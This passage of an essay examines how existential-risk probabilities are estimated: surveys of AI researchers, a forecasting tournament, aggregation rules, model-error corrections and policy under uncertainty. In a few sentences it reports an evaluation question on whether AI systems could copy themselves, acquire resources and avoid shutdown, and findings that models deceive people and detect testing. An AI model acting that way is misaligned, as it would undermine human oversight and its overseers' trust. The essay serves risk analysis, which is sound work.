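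Prediction markets, in which people trade on whether an event will happen, do poorly at estimating extinction risk because nobody could collect a winning bet. A market could still estimate the chance of a related disaster that people would survive, such as a terrorist group detonating a nuclear weapon.

The effort required is another obstacle. *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe* records Seth Baum's reply to the review that the more rigorous methods are harder to use. Beard and colleagues accept this, but argue that researchers could easily do better. For example, a single author can list the assumptions behind an estimate and say how uncertain it is with almost no extra effort. Beard and colleagues suspect that many don't because stating the uncertainty makes an estimate look less credible, and explaining the reasoning gives critics something to attack.

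### Who counts as an expert

Nobody has studied an existential catastrophe after it happened, so every potential expert lacks some relevant knowledge. A virologist may know how a germ could spread but have no special insight into whether 100 million survivors would rebuild civilization. An engineer who trains AI models may never have thought about how governments would respond to a dangerous one.

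Skill at forecasting may substitute for knowledge of the subject. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project asked more than 2,000 people to forecast world events and scored them as the results came in. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 10 percent forecast scores 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it does not. The best participants, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, did well on many subjects and beat professional intelligence analysts. But their advantage shrank considerably on questions more than a year ahead, and a question about 2100 is many decades ahead.

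Specialists may know more about a risk but also have a stake in the answer. A researcher whose salary depends on donations to prevent a catastrophe benefits when donors think it likely. An AI developer or a virologist may benefit when the public thinks their work is safe. The specialists Manheim interviewed didn't want him to quote them, because they thought that even discussing such an extreme event could damage their reputations.

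Self-selection is harder to correct than a financial interest, because it can affect people who are honest. Someone who thinks AI might end civilization has a strong reason to spend a career on the problem, while someone who thinks the idea is absurd will work on something else. A survey of specialists in AI risk will therefore find a lot of worry even if the arguments for it are weak. A survey of AI researchers in general avoids some of this bias, but most of its respondents will have spent little time on the question.

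### The 2008 conference and the surveys of AI researchers

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed participants at the 2008 Global Catastrophic Risk Conference in Oxford, asking for the probability that each of several dangers would cause human extinction before 2100. The median for an engineered pandemic was 2 percent, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie used as their highest estimate. Aird also lists medians of 5 percent for superintelligent AI, 5 percent for weapons built with molecular nanotechnology and 1 percent for nuclear war. The median for extinction from any cause was 19 percent.

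Few people today would rank nanotechnology weapons as high as AI, as the participants did in 2008. Their ranking may have been reasonable then, but it suggests that such surveys partly reflect what a small community is discussing at the time. Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers to treat the results with caution. Conference participants also hear one another's talks and socialize, so their answers are less independent than one would expect from the number of respondents.

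AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed a much larger population, people who publish at the main machine learning conferences. In 2016, 352 researchers responded. AI Impacts asked them to assume that AI would at some point be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100 percent among outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5 percent. This probability is conditional on that assumption and has no deadline, so it isn't a forecast for this century. Aird also notes that the organizers discussed whether the respondents were typical, and that machine learning researchers don't represent the whole field of AI.

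AI Impacts has since repeated the survey. In 2023 it received responses from 2,778 researchers, about 15 percent of those it contacted. AI Impacts asked some of them how likely it was that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" within the next 100 years, which is close to asking about existential catastrophe from AI. The median answer was 5 percent. The mean was higher, at about 14 percent, because a minority gave very high probabilities.

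Even with a large sample, the low response rate could distort the mean. If the 15 percent who responded gave a mean of 14 percent, and the other 85 percent would have given a mean of 2 percent, the mean for everyone would be 3.8 percent. Nobody knows whether those who didn't respond were less worried, and they may just have been busier. Still, the median has been fairly stable at 5 percent since 2016, which shows that concern about AI extends beyond people who work on its risks. Most of these researchers have no record of accurate long-range forecasts, so their answers don't show that the concern is justified.

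### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest attempt to combine subject knowledge with forecasting skill is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, known as the XPT. From June to October, 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists made forecasts individually and then discussed them in teams. The institute paid bonuses for accuracy and for persuasive reasoning. To identify specialists, two analysts independently examined applicants' publications and work history, and a third person settled disagreements.

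The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the overall results, and the table below adds the figures for particular dangers. Catastrophe means the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people remain. All figures are medians for the period to 2100, and "domain experts" are specialists in the danger concerned.

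| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% |
| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The two groups disagreed most about AI in percentage points, but their largest disagreement about extinction as a ratio was over engineered pathogens. The experts' figure there was 100 times the superforecasters', compared with about eight times for AI. Yet the groups differed by less than a factor of four on the chance of a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe implies that the superforecasters gave such a catastrophe about a 1 in 80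 chance of ending in extinction, and the experts 1 in 3. This calculation is rough, but it suggests that the two groups, like Ord and his critics, disagree mostly about how likely a terrible pandemic is to end in human extinction.

The two groups were much closer on natural disease. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that the median probability given for a catastrophe from a natural pathogen was 1 percent among superforecasters and 0.85 percent among biology experts. People can consult centuries of records about natural epidemics, and the two groups' forecasts differed more on risks without such records.

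The superforecasters also put the risk of extinction from nuclear war at about seven times the risk from engineered pathogens. Ord ranked the two the other way, putting the existential risk from nuclear war at about a thirtieth of the risk from engineered pandemics. Existential catastrophe is a broader outcome because it includes permanent collapse without extinction, but that could explain the difference only if a pandemic were far more likely than a nuclear war to cause such a collapse.

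The experts may not have been typical of their fields. About 42 percent of them, but only 9 percent of the superforecasters, said they had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which many people worry about existential risk. In the discussion below the announcement, a reader pointed out that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. The reader suggested that a biologist who agrees to spend months debating existential risk is probably more open to unusual ideas than most colleagues. The organizers did not test this, but it is a good reason not to treat the 3 percent figure as the view of AI experts in general.

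The tournament's confidence intervals can also mislead. For total extinction risk, the upper limits were only about two to five times the lower limits. But these intervals measure how precisely the sample estimates the population's median forecast, and they would shrink if the institute recruited more people. They don't measure how uncertain each forecaster was or how far the whole group might be from the truth.

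### Why months of argument changed so little

Participants had four months to exchange arguments and could earn money by persuading others, yet neither group changed the other's estimates much. Under Beckstead's advice, the groups should have moved closer together. If each had treated the other as equally reliable on extinction from AI, both would have ended up between 0.38 and 3 percent, or at about 1.7 percent if they had taken the midpoint.

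Some participants blamed the format. One said a single forecast had taken 90 minutes and comments often arrived more than a week later, when the reasons for the forecast were no longer fresh. Others wanted calls instead of written comments, or teams of three to five people instead of a dozen mostly anonymous members. Two thought people dropping out had also contributed, and one of them wondered whether being labelled an expert or a superforecaster had made people defend their side.

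In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) offer a psychological explanation. They suggest that people look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and do so more freely when there is little risk of being embarrassed by a wrong forecast. They would find the result more puzzling if participants had been methodically weighing clues about the distant future. Their evidence is that people who were strongly worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term, and also overestimated how worried others were about the long term.

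The short-term agreement has another explanation. Two people can expect the same progress by 2030 and still disagree about whether a system far more capable than people would stay under control. Neither then has any reason to make an extreme short-term forecast. Karger and colleagues' finding fits both accounts, so it doesn't show that the worried participants were reasoning badly.

Forecasting Research Institute staff also asked everyone to predict what other participants would say, because skill at this might be an early sign of good judgement. Those who did this best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. But most people assume that others think much as they do, so someone whose views were close to the average would have done well at this task whether or not the average was correct.

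Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for disease and nuclear war. Part of each answer may therefore come from a general belief about how fragile civilization is. An argument about how engineers train AI models would do little to change that belief.

Events will not settle the disagreement soon either. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* raises the question of who would have been right if people are still alive in 2100, forecasters who put the risk of extinction at 3 percent or those who put it at 0.4 percent. Survival has a probability of 97 percent on the first forecast and 99.6 percent on the second, so it would favour the second by a factor of only 1.03. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly, because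 feedback is slow and good short-term indicators are hard to find.

Shorter-term results may help a little. By mid-2025 the two groups had been about equally accurate, so neither had reason to defer to the other based on past accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to check in 2030 whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead have different views about long-term risk. If they do, that would be the first direct evidence about which forecasters to trust, though people who forecast well over eight years might not do so over eighty.

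### The adversarial collaboration on AI

In 2023 the same institute ran a smaller study as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It chose 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The concerned group were all specialists, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. The participants read and discussed one another's arguments and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds about an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100.

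At the end, the concerned group's median was 20 percent and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent, and neither group had moved much towards the other. Poor communication is therefore a less likely explanation for the XPT result, since these participants had joined specifically to understand the disagreement. One of the best cruxes they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about 1 point.

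Their views were much closer over a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group a 40 percent chance, that AI would have severe effects within a thousand years, such as extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. Many of the sceptics therefore left open the possibility that people would eventually lose control of AI, but they expected the world to change slowly and wanted strong evidence before believing that something so unusual would happen within a lifetime. The concerned group thought that building systems more capable than people was dangerous enough to put the burden of proof on anyone who expected it to go well.

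The two groups had only 22 members, and the institute chose them because they disagreed, so their medians don't show how common either view is. The exercise is useful because it located the disagreement, which was partly about timing and about how much to trust an argument for something that has never happened.

### How the wording changes the answer

The institute also surveyed members of the public. Bridget Williams describes the sample that accompanied the XPT as college graduates, largely from Britain and the United States. In an experiment, the institute asked some members of the public for the chance of extinction as a percentage and others for odds of the form "1 in X", after showing them examples of rare events. The odds format lowered the typical answer by a factor of about a million, which would turn a 5 percent risk into 1 in 20 million.

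A change in notation could not change anyone's beliefs about AI or disease by a factor of a million. Most of these people probably had no definite probability in mind and made one up from cues in the question. A scale from 0 to 100 suggests whole numbers, and many people who mean "very unlikely" will write 1 or 5. The "1 in X" format brings lotteries and lightning to mind, and the examples suggest that very large values of X are normal. Because the examples changed along with the format, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

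One reader proposed a test in which people answering in percentages would mostly see rare events, such as death by lightning, while people answering in odds would see more common ones, such as a die landing on 5. Another asked whether the specialists' estimates might also depend on the percentage format. An institute employee, speaking personally, thought the effect would be smaller for specialists, since most had already formed opinions, and for superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much weaker effect would matter. If the format changed an expert's answer by a factor of ten instead of a million, a risk of 3 percent would become 0.3 percent, close to the superforecasters' figure for AI.

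Wording does affect specialists' answers in other ways. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others when it would be possible to automate every occupation. The combined forecasts reached a 50 percent probability in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first.

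The same survey asked different groups about extinction or permanent disempowerment without a deadline. The median was 5 percent when the stated cause was "future AI advances" and 10 percent when it was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. A vivid cause makes an event easier to imagine, and people often mistake that ease for evidence that the event will happen. An organizer can reduce these errors by asking each expert both questions, showing them any contradiction and letting them revise their answers.

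### Combining the answers

Organizers combine answers because different people's mistakes may cancel. The Condorcet jury theorem describes this effect mathematically for yes-or-no questions. Suppose each person independently has a 60 percent chance of correctly judging whether a risk is above 1 percent. The majority will be right 75 percent of the time in a group of 11 and 98 percent of the time in a group of 101. If a shared bias lowers each person's chance of being right to 40 percent, the majority of 101 will be right only 2 percent of the time, and adding people makes the majority less likely to be right.

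Shared errors limit the benefit even when people are not biased in a known direction. If *n* people's errors each have variance σ² and a correlation of ρ with one another, the variance of the error in their average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

If the errors in people's estimates have a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the average of 100 estimates is only about as accurate as the average of two independent ones. The errors of people who read the same books and attend the same conferences could easily be this correlated.

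The organizer must then choose a rule. Suppose five experts put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 0.1, 1, 1, 5 and 30 percent. The mean is 37.1 divided by 5, or 7.4 percent, and the median is 1 percent. Another option is the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 30 percent becomes 0.3/0.7, or 0.429. The organizer multiplies the five odds and takes the fifth root:

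(0.00100 × 0.0101 × 0.0101 × 0.0526 × 0.429)^(1/5) = 0.0187

Converting these odds back to a probability gives 0.0187/1.0187, or 1.8 percent. The same five answers therefore give an overall estimate of 7.4, 1.8 or 1 percent, depending on how they are combined. The table shows what happens to each result when one expert's answer becomes more extreme.

| Rule | Original answers | 30% becomes 60% | 0.1% becomes 0.0001% |
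|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.4% | 13.4% | 7.4% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.8% | 2.3% | 0.5% |

The mean is the right choice if the experts represent five competing theories, exactly one of which is correct, and each is equally likely to be correct. The mean risks from separate causes also add up to the mean total risk when no two causes can happen together. The mean's weakness is that one expert's answer of 30 percent contributes 6 of the 7.4 percentage points, so the organizer should find out whether that expert knows something the others don't.

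People use the median so that a respondent who misread the question or wanted to make a political point can't move the result far. But the median also leaves out real information. It would stay at 1 percent even if the two highest answers rose to 90 percent, which is a serious fault if the two worried experts are the only ones who have studied the problem.

The argument for the geometric mean of odds is that it handles new evidence consistently. Suppose all five experts learn something that doubles the odds of catastrophe. Combining their original answers with this rule and then doubling the odds gives the same result as doubling each expert's odds first and then combining them. With the arithmetic mean, the two results differ. Doubling the odds of the original mean, 7.4 percent, gives 13.8 percent, while averaging the experts' updated answers gives 12.0 percent. The geometric mean of odds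 also suits experts who think in orders of magnitude, since an expert's move from 0.1 to 1 percent changes the result by about the same factor as a move from 1 to 10 percent.

However, this makes it very sensitive to answers near zero. In the table, changing one expert's answer from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million cuts the result by almost three-quarters. A single answer of zero would make the combined probability zero, whatever the other four experts thought. *Variation in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the XPT, therefore leaves out the zeros for every rule it compares. This avoids the problem but also raises the result, because it removes the most optimistic people.

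The median and mean can differ widely in real data too. Aird records that in July 2019, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave human extinction by 2100 a median probability of 1 percent and a mean of 8 percent. This gap comes entirely from how the forecasts were combined, and it is about as large as the gap between superforecasters' and experts' estimates of extinction from AI.

Medians cause a further problem when a forecast has several steps, as Ord's for AI does. Three experts might put the chance of superhuman AI arriving at 90, 50 and 5 percent, and the chance of catastrophe if it does at 1, 20 and 60 percent, respectively. Multiplying each expert's two numbers gives 0.9, 10 and 3 percent, with a median of 3 percent. Multiplying the medians for the two steps, 50 and 20 percent, gives 10 percent. An organizer should therefore ask each expert for the final probability as well as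 the steps.

No rule for combining answers is right for every group, and Beard and colleagues mention studies in which giving extra weight to unusual opinions worked better than simple averaging. Publishing each expert's answer lets readers apply a different rule and see whether a result depends on one person. Sandberg and Bostrom did this in 2008 by plotting all the responses to each question in an appendix.

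## How much weight the numbers can bear

An estimate may be too unreliable to act on, however carefully an organizer consults experts and combines their answers. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think every estimate of existential risk from AI is this unreliable. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they accept such forecasts as an academic exercise but want governments to ignore them, because a guess written as a percentage looks like a measurement.

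### No reference class, no theory and no record

Most risk estimates rely on a reference class, a set of similar past cases such as an insurer's records of house fires. Suggested reference classes for an AI catastrophe include animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps anyone judge whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Deaths caused by AI so far would be no better as a reference class. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from them would probably give a very low risk of extinction, but only for today's AI.

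A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases, as when astronomers use small asteroid impacts to estimate the risk of large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor see no such theory for AI, where the unknowns are how technology will progress and how people will govern it. Without one, forecasters can only guess, and their guesses differ by orders of magnitude.

They also argue that forecasters' track records can't be used to decide whose estimate to trust, because ordinary scoring hardly penalizes people who overestimate the probability of rare events. In their example, one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the second forecaster is wrong on only one question in a hundred, and then only slightly. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the first is better would take about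 a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule and a trillion under the Brier score.

A test made up entirely of rare events would detect this kind of overestimation much sooner, so they go too far in concluding that nobody could ever detect it. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 500 unrelated events a 1 percent chance when the true chance is 1 in 10,000. Most likely none of them will happen, and if 1 percent had been right, there would have been only a 0.7 percent chance of that. But someone who is accurate about rare floods or bankruptcies may still be wrong about AI, so the lack of a reference class remains a problem.

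### Decisions without numbers

A government that ignores these estimates still has to decide what to do, and its decision implies a judgement about how likely a catastrophe is. For example, officials might reject a $1 billion programme that would remove a tenth of the risk of a disaster costing $100 trillion. If they are comparing costs with benefits, they are acting as if the risk were below 1 in 10,000, because above that, the programme would be worth its price. If they state that number, other people can ask why they are so confident.

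Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that governments must consider more than costs and benefits. They argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject, and that it owes the public an explanation, which a forecaster's hunch is not. This is a good argument against banning openly released AI models because of someone's unexplained 10 percent estimate, but a much weaker one against funding research. It also doesn't make inaction neutral, since people who believe in the danger can reasonably object to a government that leaves them exposed.

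Narayanan and Kapoor also make their own probability judgements. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A commenter asked how they could be confident of that if the forecasts are so unreliable. They also recount that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the risk at only 15 percent. They would reserve that word for a risk about a thousand times lower, or roughly 0.015 percent.

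They use Khan's remark to show that people interpret the same number very differently. Ord defends stating numbers because words have this problem too. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, cites an exercise in which 23 NATO officers assigned different probabilities to the same phrases.

The reply also contains an accidental example of how numbers expose mistakes. Its author imagines a person who puts the existential risk from AI at 1 in a million, and who gives a 1 percent chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. After such an attack, this person might raise the estimate to 1 in 1,000. But by Bayes' rule, the new estimate can't be higher than the old one divided by the probability of the attack:

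0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000. Someone who would really move to 1 in 1,000 must have started at 1 in 100,000 or higher. If the person had said "almost certainly not" before the attack and "unlikely" after it, nobody could have found the inconsistency.

### The narrowness of the field

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) criticize the people who produce the numbers as well as their methods. Most researchers on existential risk work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of their funding comes from very rich donors. The field's most influential texts also share unusual ethical views, in which the future matters mainly because it could contain a vast number of happy lives, including those of enhanced or digital people. Cremer and Kemp point out that under Bostrom's definition, a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major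 technological progress would be an existential catastrophe. They doubt that many people would consider that as bad as extinction, and want researchers to study the probability of extinction separately from which futures are good.

Cremer and Kemp also object that existential risk researchers usually take one hazard at a time and ask whether it could kill everyone. Climate and disaster specialists also study how vulnerable people are, how one failure causes others, and what harm the response might do. An estimate that omits these things may be too low. But Cremer and Kemp think the usual approach favours speculative dangers such as AI, because there is less evidence to contradict a story about how they could kill everyone. They add that a figure like Ord's 1 in 6 sounds scientific to the public although nobody knows how to check it, and that journalists have repeatedly reported it as the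 probability of extinction.

Members of a narrow group are likely to share mistakes, but the group's narrowness doesn't show whether its estimates are too high or too low. Surveys of machine learning researchers also found some concern outside the group. Cremer and Kemp suggest that a risk should pass some test of plausibility before it receives much attention, but somebody would then have to judge how probable the risk is. They want wider and more democratic participation in such judgements. That would help more with deciding which risks are worth taking than with technical questions that few people have studied.

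Thorstad objects that the evidence for Ord's pandemic estimate is far too weak to support the number, but this doesn't settle how far readers should defer to an author they respect. A reader might find that Ord's published arguments support only 0.1 percent, but see a 20 percent chance that his 1 in 30 reflects good reasons he didn't write down. That reader's estimate should be about 0.75 percent, almost all of which depends on trust in Ord. The reader should also give some weight to the experts who Thorstad says are sceptical. Readers need less trust in an author who shows every step, because they can check the steps themselves.

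### The chance that the argument is wrong

Very small estimates have a weakness of their own, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain with a simple formula. A scientist who calculates the probability of a disaster has really calculated it on the assumption that the argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

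P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose an argument gives a risk of 1 in 100 million. It looks solid, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw, and if it does, the risk is 1 in 1,000. The total is

(0.00000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) = 0.00000101

or about 1 in a million. This is a hundred times the original figure, and 99 percent of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Lowering the original figure further would achieve almost nothing. Ord and colleagues start from 1 in a billion in their own example, and they also get just over 1 in a million.

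A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospitals get about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. A sound calculation can also rest on a faulty theory. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it from within.

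Ord and colleagues apply the formula to particle accelerators, which some people feared could destroy the Earth. Physicists had calculated that the risk of one such disaster at Brookhaven National Laboratory's collider was below 2 in a billion per year. Their argument took about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 percent chance of at least one mistake. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in the argument. The physicists had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without allowing for an observer-selection effect like the one in the argument about natural risk. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year, so an argument can be flawed even though its conclusion is true.

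*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability of disaster below 10^−40 for the larger collider at CERN. The paper suggests a 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 chance that the safety assessment is wrong, which makes the 10^−40 almost irrelevant. The total probability then depends on how likely a disaster is if the assessment is wrong, and Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea of this. Their method shows that 10^−40 is far too confident but can't produce a reliable estimate to replace it.

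A second, independent argument is the best remedy. If two such arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. In the example, the risk from error then falls from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion. The assessment for CERN used three arguments about black holes, each meant to hold if the previous one failed.

Doubt about an argument for an event's probability doesn't always raise that probability. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives the example of Bob, who has a ticket in a lottery that might be fixed. That possibility doesn't change his chance of winning, because there is no more reason to think somebody fixed it for him than for anyone else. Raising an estimate because the argument might be wrong therefore requires some reason to think the event is more likely if the argument fails.

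Thorstad's probabilities for Carlsmith's six premises about AI multiply to 0.00002 percent. If there is a 1 in 10 chance that his reasoning contains a serious mistake, and a 1 percent risk of catastrophe if it does, the total risk is about 0.1 percent, or 5,000 times as high. If Thorstad had already allowed for being wrong when he chose his probabilities, this correction would count the same doubt twice. But a result that small suggests he left little room for error.

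### Whether high estimates need the same correction

The formula works in both directions, and Ord and colleagues note that doubt should lower an extremely high estimate. If an argument makes catastrophe 99 percent likely, has a 10 percent chance of being flawed, and leaves a 5 percent risk if it is, the total is

(0.99 × 0.9) + (0.05 × 0.1) = 0.896

or about 90 percent. That may look like a small change, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe has risen from 1 to 10 percent.

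A 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed makes almost no difference to an estimate of 10 percent. But arguments about AI are much more likely than that to be flawed. If the argument for 10 percent has only an even chance of being sound, and the risk is 0.1 percent if it isn't, the total risk is about 5 percent. Even if the risk were zero when the argument fails, the total would still be 5 percent. To bring 10 percent down to 0.1 percent, a critic would have to be at least 99 percent sure that the argument is unsound.

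General doubt can therefore raise a tiny estimate by a factor of thousands but can't lower a moderate one nearly as much. Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons to distrust a figure of 10 percent. To show that the risk is negligible, they would also need specific reasons to think that people will keep control of AI. This limit on how far doubt can lower an estimate applies only if the estimate comes from an argument with some chance of being sound, so it doesn't support a made-up number.

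### Choosing without a sharp number

Philosophers who think that evidence may not support one exact probability often recommend imprecise probabilities. On this approach, a person holds a set of probabilities, such as everything from 0.1 to 10 percent, and works out how good each option is under each one. If the same option is best under all of them, the person can choose it without settling on a number. Otherwise, they need a further rule for choosing.

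In an invented example, a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units. A safeguard costs 1 unit and halves the risk, while halting the technology costs 30 units and cuts the risk by 90%. The table gives the total expected cost of each option, which is the cost of the measure plus 1,000 times the remaining risk. Regret is the extra expected cost compared with the best option for the same initial risk.

| Option | Cost if the risk is 0.1% | Cost if the risk is 10% | Largest regret |
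|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1.0 | 100 | 60 |
| Safeguard | 1.5 | 51 | 11 |
| Halt | 30.1 | 40 | 29.1 |

No option is best in both columns. One cautious rule is to choose the option with the lowest worst-case expected cost, which is the halt. But this rule uses only the upper limit, so the result is the same whether 10 percent is the most likely value or barely possible. Minimizing the largest regret leads to the safeguard instead. Anyone with a single estimate between 0.2 and 7.25 percent would also choose the safeguard. Both averages calculated earlier for the philosopher's range, 1.45 and 5 percent, fall between those limits, so this decision doesn't depend on which is right.

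Robust choice means choosing measures that work reasonably well whichever view is correct. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help, or at least do no harm, if their main assumptions are false. Their examples include early warning systems, research on AI risks, compulsory reporting of harmful incidents and legal protection for whistleblowers.

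Some choices can't be robust, because a measure that reduces one danger increases another. Releasing powerful models openly gives more people the means of defence and keeps a few companies from controlling the technology. But if superintelligent AI is possible, open release could make it harder to control. Limiting the number of organizations with powerful AI has the opposite effects. Narayanan and Kapoor favour openness for now, with some caution and a readiness to change course. Changing course would be difficult after an open release, since nobody can recall a model that people have copied.

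Stating how much confidence an estimate deserves can also change the decision by helping people judge whether to look for more evidence. In the invented example, suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0.1 or 10 percent. The safeguard is then the best choice, with an average cost of 26.25 units. If a study could reveal the true figure first, people would do nothing at 0.1 percent and halt the technology at 10 percent, at an average cost of 20.5 units. The study would therefore be worth up to 5.75 units, almost six times the price of the safeguard. If no research could narrow the uncertainty, a study would be worth nothing, even though the average risk was the same.

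Narayanan and Kapoor draw a similar distinction. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. More observations are unlikely to settle whether there will be a nuclear war in the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor think a catastrophe from misaligned AI is more like the asteroid, because research could show whether the danger is real. If they are right, paying for that research is a good decision for most of the probabilities in the philosopher's range, provided that the research gives an answer in time.

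### Which decisions change between 0.1 and 10 percent

With 8 billion people alive, a 0.1 percent chance of extinction amounts to 8 million expected deaths, and a 10 percent chance to 800 million. These figures leave out future generations, so people can accept them without sharing the ethical views that Cremer and Kemp criticize. Whether a measure is worth taking depends on how much of the risk it removes. A programme that removed a hundredth of a 0.1 percent risk would save an expected 80,000 lives, which could justify a large budget.

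Cheap measures with few side effects are therefore worthwhile at either figure. They include detecting outbreaks early, testing AI models before release and studying how to control them. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute) also recommends better screening of synthetic biology orders and more help for hospitals and power grids in finding weaknesses in their computer systems. These measures would prevent smaller disasters too, so some would be worth their cost even if the existential risk were zero.

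The decision is different for measures that are very expensive or create dangers of their own, such as halting AI development, banning open models or setting up the worldwide surveillance that Bostrom describes. Suppose surveillance halved the existing risk but added a 1 percent risk of permanent dictatorship. It would reduce a total risk of 10 percent to 6 percent, but raise a risk of 0.1 percent to 1.05 percent. Cremer and Kemp give some evidence that such harm is realistic. Governments have often kept emergency powers after the emergency ended, and one study of natural disasters found more deaths where governments used more of these powers, after adjusting for the severity of the disasters.

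Kapoor and Narayanan want stronger justification for measures that act on predicted harm, restrict people who aren't responsible for it or bypass normal democratic procedures. A rough estimate may be enough to justify research, but it is a poor basis for a measure that would be justified if the probability were 10 percent but not if it were 1 percent. If the philosopher's lower limit of "0" means 1 in a billion, the expected number of deaths is eight, and even cheap measures would need some other justification.

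### Official assessments in 2025 and 2026

Official assessments have mostly described the disagreement about loss of control without giving a probability. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written for governments by an international group of experts, says that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and others see a modest likelihood that deserves attention because the outcome would be so severe. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) repeats this description and adds that AI systems at the time were not capable enough for people to lose control of them. The next edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026), lists assessing this risk as a separate research priority.

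The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes growing evidence from tests that AI models can deceive people and can tell when they are being tested. But it finds the evidence insufficient to show whether such behaviour would develop into loss of control. It lists the lack of uncertainty estimates and detailed threat models among the main gaps. It also says that experts find it hard to decide when a model is likely enough to undermine human control that safeguards should be compulsory. That decision requires judging both how likely the model is to undermine control and how much risk is acceptable, and better evidence can settle only the likelihood.

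Lawmakers have acted without waiting for an agreed probability. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) explains that California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the critical safety incidents that AI developers should identify and report. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats loss of control as a systemic risk that companies must assess and reduce. These duties make sense whether the probability is 0.1 or 10 percent. However, the *Playbook* found no common definition of loss of control clear enough to act on, so two companies could assess different things under the same name.

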